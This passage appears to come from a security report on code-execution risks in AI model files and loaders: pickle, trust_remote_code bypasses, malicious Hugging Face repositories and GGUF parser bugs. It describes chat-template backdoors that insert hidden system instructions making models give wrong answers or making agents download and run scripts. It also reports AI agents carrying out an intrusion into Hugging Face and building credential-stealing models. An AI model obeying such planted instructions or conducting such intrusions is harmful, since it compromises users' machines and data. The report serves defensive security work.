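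Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw on 5 February, and the developers fixed it in version 1.0.26. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15679* (2026) gives two severity scores, 7.8 and 8.8, which differ only in whether opening a downloaded file counts as a local attack or a network attack. OpenCVE lists no known exploitation. Its statement that no fix exists is probably wrong, because Zero Day Initiative links to the changes that fixed the flaw.

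In December 2025, Zero Day Initiative published two older reports of flaws in Hugging Face's Diffusers and Transformers libraries as "0-days", its label for flaws it makes public before the vendor has fixed them. The flaw in Transformers affected an old language model called Transformer-XL. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution* (2025), it had first submitted that report in November 2024.

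### Three kinds of repair

Replacing pickle with a data-only message format, as Meta and Modular did, is the most thorough repair. An attacker who reaches the port can then send false data but cannot make the deserializer run code. CERT/CC recommends this change to all projects. It takes more work than using pickle, because developers have to define each message explicitly and find another way to send any object that the new format cannot describe. The vLLM maintainers called the fix "fairly invasive" and gave that as a reason for leaving the old engine alone. A data-only format will not work for a feature that is meant to accept functions from users, as SGLang's dill option seems to be.

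NVIDIA chose to authenticate messages in TensorRT-LLM by signing them with HMAC, the method that Python's manual suggests for pickles. This suits an inference server because the same owner controls both ends of the connection. It requires few code changes and lets the receiver reject messages from anyone without the key.

HMAC signing does not protect a group of machines once an attacker takes over one of them, because that machine can sign malicious pickles that the others will load. It would not have solved the main problem in vLLM, where the danger came from a compromised primary machine. The program also has to check the signature everywhere it unpickles data. Corgea describes two later deserialization flaws in TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-33255 and CVE-2026-24142, and cites a change in which NVIDIA replaced a pickle call instead of adding another signature.

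The easiest response is to warn users. vLLM's maintainers told users of its old engine to keep it on a secure network, and Singapore's agency had to give TorchServe's users similar advice about settings. A warning helps administrators who read it and know how their network is set up, but it leaves the flaw in place for everyone else, including developers who later copy the code without the advisory.

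### The trusted-network argument

The maintainers who rely on warnings have a reasonable case. The processes of an inference server are parts of one program running on different machines, and people don't usually expect a program to protect itself from its own parts. Companies already keep databases and other internal services behind firewalls. In vLLM's case, the flaw affected an uncommon setup of an engine that was off by default, so the maintainers could reasonably spend their time on other work.

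The argument depends on administrators keeping these ports private, and many have not. In 2023 Oligo Security ran a simple scan and found tens of thousands of internet addresses with TorchServe open to attack, including many that belonged to Fortune 500 companies. Two years later the company found thousands of ZeroMQ ports on the public internet, some of them clearly part of working inference servers.

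The second figure is weaker evidence than the TorchServe count, which concerns one program with known flaws. Oligo searched for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection, which identify the messaging library but not the program using it. Many of those programs may have nothing to do with AI or never use pickle. Oligo also has a commercial interest, since it sells software that detects such attacks.

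Careless administrators are only partly to blame for exposed servers. TorchServe's management interface and SGLang's scheduler both accepted outside connections by default, and CERT/CC notes that an earlier SGLang component did so without users being aware of it. Developers who say that a port belongs on a trusted network can make the program listen only on localhost by default, so that an administrator who needs several machines has to open the port deliberately.

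A private network can't always be trusted, because an intruder may already be inside the firewall, as in the Java attacks. Such an intruder could use an inference server's computing power and read customers' prompts. In ShadowRay, an earlier campaign that Oligo cites, attackers used AI servers to mine cryptocurrency, though they got in through a different kind of flaw.

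## Python code shipped beside the weights

Safetensors protects only the weights, so users still have to decide whether to run any Python code that comes with a model. In 2026, settings files and datasets also turned out to be ways to run code.

### The remote-code option

Hugging Face's Transformers library contains Python code for many model architectures. When a user loads a model by name, the library reads the architecture's name from the repository's settings file, builds the model with its own code and fills in the weights.

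This fails if Transformers does not contain the architecture. The model's developers can then put their own Python files in the model's repository for Transformers to run. They could contribute the code to the library instead, but nobody could load the model through Transformers until Hugging Face had accepted the code and users had upgraded.

Users decide whether to run this code with the `trust_remote_code` option, which is off by default. With the option off, Transformers should use only its own code. According to Penligent's *CVE-2026-4372, the Transformers Config Bug That Broke Model Loading*, the documentation tells users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* points out that companies write security policies around the option and that automated tools search programs for it.

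The option to run remote code is all or nothing, whereas PyTorch's restricted loader lets a programmer allow one extra callable at a time. Someone who turns on remote code to get a new type of layer also lets the publisher's code read passwords and contact other computers. A publisher can include the option in the sample code on a model's page, and people may copy it without noticing.

### Scripts in datasets

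Datasets could once include loading scripts, which carried the same risk. Hugging Face's website has a viewer that displays the rows of a dataset. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face's developers explain that they had to disable the viewer for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it". They advised publishers to remove the script and store the data in a standard format such as CSV, a plain-text table.

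Version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's `datasets` library no longer runs scripts or supports the remote-code option. It had been released by 9 July 2025, when an automated tool proposed the upgrade to another project in GitHub's *fix(deps): update dependency datasets to v4* (2025).

The change stopped some well-known datasets from loading. In the thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user got an error because that dataset, a standard collection for training programs to find names in text, still relies on a script. People who replied suggested using a converted copy from another account or an older version of the library, but the older version brings back the scripts and their risks. Another user got a similar error while following a Hugging Face tutorial.

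Hugging Face could remove scripts from datasets more easily than from models because most datasets fit into rows and columns. A new model architecture is a new sequence of calculations, which developers usually describe in code.

### The fake OpenAI model of May 2026

An attacker does not need the remote-code option if users will run a script themselves. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information from text. OpenAI had released the real model only in April, according to The Hacker News (2026).

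HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes how the attacker copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main difference was in the instructions, which told users to download the repository and start a script.

The script first printed fake training results so that it looked like a normal model loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without showing it to the user. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could change it without editing the repository. On Windows, the command eventually installed a program that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

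The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fit neither pattern.

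The 244,000 downloads are poor evidence of how many people a crude attack can reach, although Pluto Security cites them for this purpose. Automated downloads may account for most of the total, and a person who downloaded the files still had to start the script on Windows. HiddenLayer does not estimate the number of victims. The fake popularity probably still helped the attacker, because it put the repository at the top of a list that real users read.

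HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with nearly the same script. The account had uploaded them on 24 April, almost two weeks before the discovery, under names such as DeepSeek and Qwen, two well-known model families. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it.

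### When libraries ignored the user's refusal

Leaving the remote-code option off protects users only if the library enforces that setting. On 4 June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that let Transformers run a stranger's Python code even with the option off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). The official record of the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, was published on 24 May. That record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution* (2026, title shortened), identifies `trust_remote_code` as the protection that failed.

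The attack began with the settings file, which is in JSON, a data-only format. Transformers read the file safely but then copied every field into the model's configuration, including some that the developers had intended only for internal use. One of those fields selected the code for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the parts of a text to each other.

Since March 2025, Transformers had been able to download faster versions of such code, called kernels, from Hugging Face. An attacker could use the internal field to select a kernel in a repository they controlled. Transformers would then download and run the Python code there without asking the user.

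Hugging Face's developers had anticipated part of the problem. When Transformers read a settings file, it discarded the public version of the same setting, and when it saved a file, it removed the internal field. But it did not remove the internal field from files it read. A short allowlist of the fields a downloaded file may set would have blocked it.

The CVE record lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security lists only those from 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, because earlier versions lacked the code that made the attack possible. Hugging Face released the repaired version on 4 March 2026.

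The number of people at risk is hard to estimate. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, but the attack also required an optional package for kernels, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users was probably much smaller. Pluto Security says the optional package is common on servers with graphics processors, which tend to hold the most valuable data. The CVE record listed no known attacks as of 26 May.

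CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) also notes that Hugging Face fixed the flaw quietly. A quiet fix gives attackers less notice while people upgrade, but users also have less reason to hurry. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about 23% of the total.

Researchers found several other programs that overrode the user's choice. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28373* (2026) describes a flaw in the inference server vLLM, where two files always enabled remote code for parts of a model, even if the user had explicitly refused it. A second flaw in Transformers affected LightGlue, a type of model that matches points between images. According to GCVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the library read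 the option's value from the downloaded settings file, so the publisher could enable remote code without the user's consent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports three more flaws, published on 27 July, in Hugging Face's library for image generators.

Kemerer, writing for CERT/CC in August 2026, describes a Hugging Face function that saves a publisher's files to disk before the user has agreed to run them. Even if the user declines, the files stay there, and the library may run them later when it loads a model the user does trust. There was no patch when Kemerer wrote the note.

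These flaws have different causes, but most arose when a library loaded one component as part of loading another. A model can consist of several smaller models, each with its own settings, and a kernel comes from a separate repository. Developers had to pass the user's choice along at every such step, and a single omission could bypass it.

### How a dataset ran code inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on Hugging Face's servers and gave an intruder control of one of the programs that process uploaded datasets. This processing is automatic, so nobody at Hugging Face had to open the dataset. According to the security software company Elastic, OpenAI said on 21 July that its own AI models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

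Hugging Face published two accounts. The first, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), came out on 16 July, while the company was still investigating. The second, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary at length. The accounts differ on how the intruder got in:

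| | First disclosure, 16 July | Later account, 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| First entry point | A dataset loader that ran remote code | An HDF5 file that made the worker reveal local files, without running code |
| Second entry point | A template in the dataset's settings that ran code | The same |
| Customer data reached | Not yet known | Five datasets, and technical records of searches |

HDF5, the scientific data format that Keras also uses, lets a file store its numbers in a separate file and record only their location. The malicious dataset gave the location of files on the worker itself, and the worker read them and returned their contents as if they were part of the dataset. The intruder obtained passwords, access tokens and the worker's source code this way. A format that cannot specify code to run can still be dangerous if it can refer to other files.

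The second entry point was a template, a text with gaps that a program fills in. The worker used Jinja2, a template language that can also evaluate expressions, so the intruder could run any code on the worker by putting their own expressions in the dataset's settings. This is also why chat templates written in Jinja2 need a restricted engine.

The later account describes a loader controlled by settings, and neither entry point required a dataset script. The first disclosure might suggest otherwise, that Hugging Face was still running these scripts a year after dropping them from its library. Removing scripts had closed one way of running code, but the worker still treated parts of the settings supplied by a stranger as instructions.

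Elastic reports that the intruder first tried to make the worker fetch cloud credentials over the network, but the loader's allowlist of web addresses blocked those attempts. The intruder then turned to local files, which the allowlist did not cover.

From the worker, the intruder took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and entered several internal groups of servers between 9 and 13 July. The five customer datasets appeared to contain exercises and solutions related to OpenAI's test. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). It also checked its published software packages and found them clean.

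That check was important because the intruder had moved towards the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code. A malicious change to Transformers could have reached far more people than any of the fake models found so far.

### The credential stealer of 24 November

The malicious models that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 used the remote-code option as designed. JFrog described them in "The Agent That Robbed Itself", which ThreatRoundup summarises. The first was a fake version of Meta's Llama. It contained no usable weights and offered three ways to run the same kind of attack:

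| Route | What blocks it by default | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Python files named in the settings file | The remote-code option is off | Users who turn it on |
| Two malicious pickle files | PyTorch 2.6 and later refuse them | Users of older versions, or those who disable the restricted loader |
| A chat template that tries to escape its restricted engine | Transformers runs templates in that engine | Users of inference servers that run templates without restrictions |

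Current versions of both libraries, with default settings, therefore protected users from all three. The Python files were probably the attacker's most promising route, because many users have a legitimate reason to turn on the remote-code option but much less reason to use an old version of PyTorch.

If the code ran, it collected passwords and access tokens from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the first model went online, the code ran on the computer that had created the model. That upload revealed the attacker's own OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From this, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model. ARTEX combines AI agents with tools for exploring other people's systems, and researchers had found more than 1,400 copies of it exposed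 online, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

The second model appeared five hours later under a new user name. It had no weights and therefore no pickle for the hub's scanners to flag. Its code searched for the settings of particular database and messaging programs, which suggests that the attacker was targeting a specific company or service.

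Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day. Only two were finished malicious models, nine were failed or incomplete tests of another way to run code, and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no real victim, and it had better evidence for this than most such findings have, because both storage repositories were empty.

### Reading the files and pinning a version

ThreatRoundup advises never turning on remote code for a model without first reading its Python files. This is easier than checking a pickle because the files are ordinary text. A programmer can notice code that opens a network connection, reads stored passwords or starts another program without understanding every calculation in a new architecture. A neural network normally needs to do none of these things.

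Reading the code can still miss an attack. In the fake OpenAI model, the function that fetched the attacker's command had a name suggesting that it checked the file for damage, and the command was not in the repository. Someone examining a model built for the June flaw would have found no suspicious Python files, because the code was in a second repository. A reader has to follow every reference to code stored elsewhere, including those in the settings file.

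The publisher can also change the files after someone has read them. Hugging Face keeps every version of a repository and gives each one an identifier. A user can pin the version they checked by passing its identifier to the loading function, which then ignores later changes. This protects them if the publisher turns malicious or an attacker steals the publisher's account, but they also miss fixes until they review and pin a newer version.

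Pinning does not protect against a version that was malicious from the start. It also covers only the pinned repository, so code that downloads files from elsewhere while it runs can still get a different file each time, as the May attacker's script did.

### Isolating the machine that loads the model

Isolation limits the damage when other precautions fail. A user can load an unknown model on a separate machine, or in a closed-off environment on the same computer, such as a container or virtual machine. If that environment holds no passwords, private data or connections to other systems, there is little for malicious code to steal.

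Many people put a model in a container but also give the container the access tokens and cloud passwords that their other programs use. Hugging Face's worker also ran in a container, but its settings contained secrets, and the intruder got from there to the host machine. Hugging Face then rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and tightened the rules for what its server clusters may run.

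Network access needs limits as well. Allowing connections only to approved sites would have stopped the script in the fake OpenAI model from fetching its command, unless the text-sharing site was approved. It would not have stopped the November models from sending stolen data to Hugging Face, which a machine that downloads models has to be able to reach. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes malware from April that also stored stolen data in private datasets there.

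ThreatRoundup therefore recommends that companies let their model-loading servers download from Hugging Face but block uploads. Withholding the company's Hugging Face token is not enough, because the November models included their own. The block has to be in the network, outside the machine that runs the model, so that malicious code cannot switch it off. Users who try many unknown models can also delete the whole environment after each one, which removes any files that a library saved before the user refused to run them.

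## The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

A GGUF file cannot specify a function for the loading program to call, and loading one runs no Python. In November 2026 the owners of two Hugging Face accounts still used GGUF models to spread malware. They altered the chat templates so that the models would output a harmful command to a person or an AI agent. The attack worked only if the person or agent ran the command.

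### Why people run GGUF models at home

Few people could run a large language model on their own computer before March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp. Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that Gerganov wanted to run a model on a MacBook using 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in four bits. A model with seven billion weights then takes about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14, small enough for many laptops.

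GGUF followed that August. According to its specification, reproduced in Debian's *gguf.md*, one file should hold everything a program needs to load a model, and programmers should be able to read it with little code and no extra libraries. The developers rejected existing formats because some required additional software, handled 4-bit weights poorly or had no place for the tokenizer's vocabulary. The specification does not list security among its goals or its objections to other formats.

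Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, a desktop application built on llama.cpp, made GGUF files easy to use. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of quantized models on Hugging Face in April 2026. The companies that train models usually publish only the full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the smaller versions, so home users often download a well-known model from someone they have never heard of.

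### What a GGUF file contains

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters "GGUF", the version of the format, and the number of tensors and settings |
| Settings | Named values, including the architecture, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template |
| Tensor table | The name, shape, number type and position of each tensor |
| Weights | The numbers, with padding so that each tensor starts at a multiple of 32 bytes (unless a setting changes this) |

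A setting can be a number, a true-or-false value, a piece of text or a list of these. The architecture setting is just a name, such as "llama", and the program must already contain the code for that architecture.

The chat template is also stored as text, but the program runs it as a script before every reply. Its output marks which parts of the conversation come from the user, the model and the system message. A system message contains instructions from whoever set the model up, and developers train models to prioritize them. Templates need some logic to do this, so the template language, Jinja2, includes conditions and loops.

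llama.cpp and similar programs run templates in a restricted engine that has no access to Python or the operating system. Some Python programs have left out this restriction, including the inference server SGLang, where Cyber Security News reports that a template in a GGUF file could run code on the server (CVE-2026-5760). The November attackers did not need such a flaw, because their templates only added text.

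### How the two campaigns worked

The larger campaign came from a new account, Mir2k, which created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two offered "uncensored" models, from which someone has removed the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Such models are popular, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 of them on the hub in July. They often come from someone other than the original developer, so an unfamiliar uploader is not unusual.

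Both Mir2k files had a Windows program attached after the last tensor, where loaders never read. The models worked normally, and at first their templates were clean. On 26 November the uploader replaced the templates with ones that added a hidden system message instructing the model to begin every answer with a certain command. Running that command on Windows would extract the program from the model file and start it.

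The program was a remote access trojan. According to KIberblick, it could read passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, though not those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It could also record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Ending its process would crash Windows.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November. Their template did nothing until the user's latest message contained a very common phrase, then inserted a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün, the researcher who found the models, could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

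Both attacks needed a person or an agent to act after the model had loaded. The Mir2k attack relied on people copying a command that appeared at the top of every answer, whatever the question, and many users would probably have taken this for a fault. The timdedid attack did not have to fool a person, but it worked only if the model followed the hidden instruction and the agent had permission to carry it out.

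### What the scan found

Düzgün published the scan of 26 November through a project called Malspark. The scan covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 226,310 of these contained GGUF files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them.

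Düzgün found only the five malicious models, about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories, which is close to the rates of real malware in Ali and Case's two scans of new uploads. Düzgün's figure leaves out anything that Hugging Face or an uploader had already deleted, and any attack that hid its instructions in a way the scan did not check for.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November:

| Models | Downloads |
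|---|---|
| First Mir2k model | 1,488 |
| Second Mir2k model | 458 |
| Three timdedid models | 482 |

Düzgün's headline includes the phrase "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Even a count of people would be a poor measure of infections, because anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the template that was meant to start it, and the trojan ran only on Windows. Nobody knows how many users or agents ran the commands.

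Within about a day of Düzgün's report, Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy. By then the count had reached 2,807, according to Faisal. One timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library on 29 November, when its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed, without downloading the model, that the file's cryptographic fingerprint matched the one Düzgün had published.

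Faisal also reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files while they were online. The files contained no pickle data for the pickle scanners to detect. KIberblick points out that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. The first Mir2k model was based on one with nine billion weights, which would take about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each.

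### What safetensors would have prevented

A safetensors loader rejects a file that continues after its last tensor, so Mir2k could not have attached the trojan to a safetensors file in the same way. GGUF loaders could make a similar check, because the tensor table shows where the last tensor ends. Such a check would have been only a modest obstacle, since an attacker can keep the malware on another website, as timdedid did with its script. Safetensors also does not stop an attacker from hiding malware in the weights, as HiddenLayer did in its ransomware test. Düzgün traces that method to a 2021 study called EvilModel.

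Safetensors does not protect against a malicious chat template. Chat models in safetensors and PyTorch formats come with the same kind of template, which can add hidden text in the same way. The template is usually in a separate file in the repository, which is easier to open and read than a template inside a model file of several gigabytes.

### Earlier laboratory tests

The security company Pillar Security published a demonstration of poisoned templates, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, in July 2025, 16 months before the November attacks. The company also warned that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a malicious one.

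Fogel and colleagues, who work at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, then tested 18 models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions with a clean template and 500 with a poisoned one, both with and without a trigger phrase. When the trigger phrase appeared, the poisoned template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, the poisoned template made almost no difference, so a user who tested the model first would probably have noticed nothing.

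The effect varied between models:

| Model | Correct with clean template | Correct with poisoned template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 92.8% | 29.6% |

Larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models followed the hidden instruction more reliably than smaller ones. Fogel and colleagues think this is because larger models are better at following instructions in general, though the study does not establish the cause. Three of the models gave similar results whether they ran on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM or SGLang, because all four programs run the template before the model receives any input.

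The researchers also tested agents on simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. With the trigger present, the template got the agent to carry out the attacker's task in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3 often worked mainly on the user's task, or reached its length limit while reasoning. The timdedid models were an even smaller version of Qwen3, so the attack in those files may often have failed even where an agent had the necessary permissions.

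Existing defences for agents did not help much because they check for instructions hidden in outside material such as emails and web pages, while the template's text reaches the model as a trusted system message. In a second set of tests, one defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed at all its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and their screenshot of one shows a completed scan with no warning. They had reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later the company decided that it concerned how the site displays templates and was not a vulnerability. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

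Hugging Face's argument has some merit, since the template engine works as intended and many legitimate templates also add system messages. LM Studio's answer is harder to accept because most users do not know that a model file contains a script, and those who check it on the website may see a different template from the one they will run.

### Checking a template

The template is ordinary text, so someone who has it can usually see what it does. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing it with the one the original developer published. But companies often change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions, so many differences are harmless. The researchers also propose that hubs search templates for suspicious combinations of steps, but accept that a careful attacker could disguise these.

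A hub could also have people read the templates. Most uploaders reuse an existing template, so in April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different ones in about 180,000 GGUF repositories. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* counted around 2,600 in January. If the two counts are comparable, about six new templates appeared each day, few enough for a small team to review. The hub could then recognise approved templates automatically and hold back the rest. It would have to repeat the check after every change, since Mir2k's templates were clean when first uploaded.

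In the meantime, ThreatRoundup recommends giving the program a reviewed template to use instead of the one in the file.

### Memory errors in GGUF parsers

A crafted GGUF file can also exploit a bug in the parser. Such an attack could run code while the file loads, without a person or an agent doing anything further.

Francesco Benvenuto of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found several such errors in llama.cpp. Talos' *TALOS-2024-1912* describes one in the code that reads lists and text in the settings (CVE-2024-21825). GCVE's *CVE-2024-23496* (2024) covers another, in a function that reads text. Either error could let a crafted file run code. The data company Databricks found the errors independently at about the same time. According to Talos' *Talos Vulnerability Report* (2024), llama.cpp's developers released a patch on 29 January 2024, the day Talos contacted them, and Talos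 published the details four weeks later.

These errors begin when a size calculation overflows. Suppose a counter goes up to 255 and then starts again at 0. A file declares 64 items of 5 bytes each, which need 320 bytes, but the counter ends at 64. The program reserves 64 bytes and then writes 320, overwriting adjacent memory. Real counters are far larger, but an attacker can declare sizes large enough to overflow them too. Rust limited the danger of a similar error in safetensors, but llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which don't provide the same protection.

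More errors followed, described in OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025), OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026):

| Flaw | Made public | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49847 | June 2025 | The tokenizer's vocabulary could overflow the memory reserved for it | Build b5662 |
| CVE-2025-53630 | July 2025 | A size calculation overflowed | A change that missed some cases |
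| CVE-2026-27940 | 12 March 2026 | The same kind of overflow in the cases missed in 2025 | Build b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298 | 24 March 2026 | False dimensions could make an enormous tensor appear to need only 4 megabytes | Build b7824 |

Builds b8146 and later fix all four flaws, and existing GGUF files still work with them. People who use llama.cpp through another application depend on its developers to include a fixed build.
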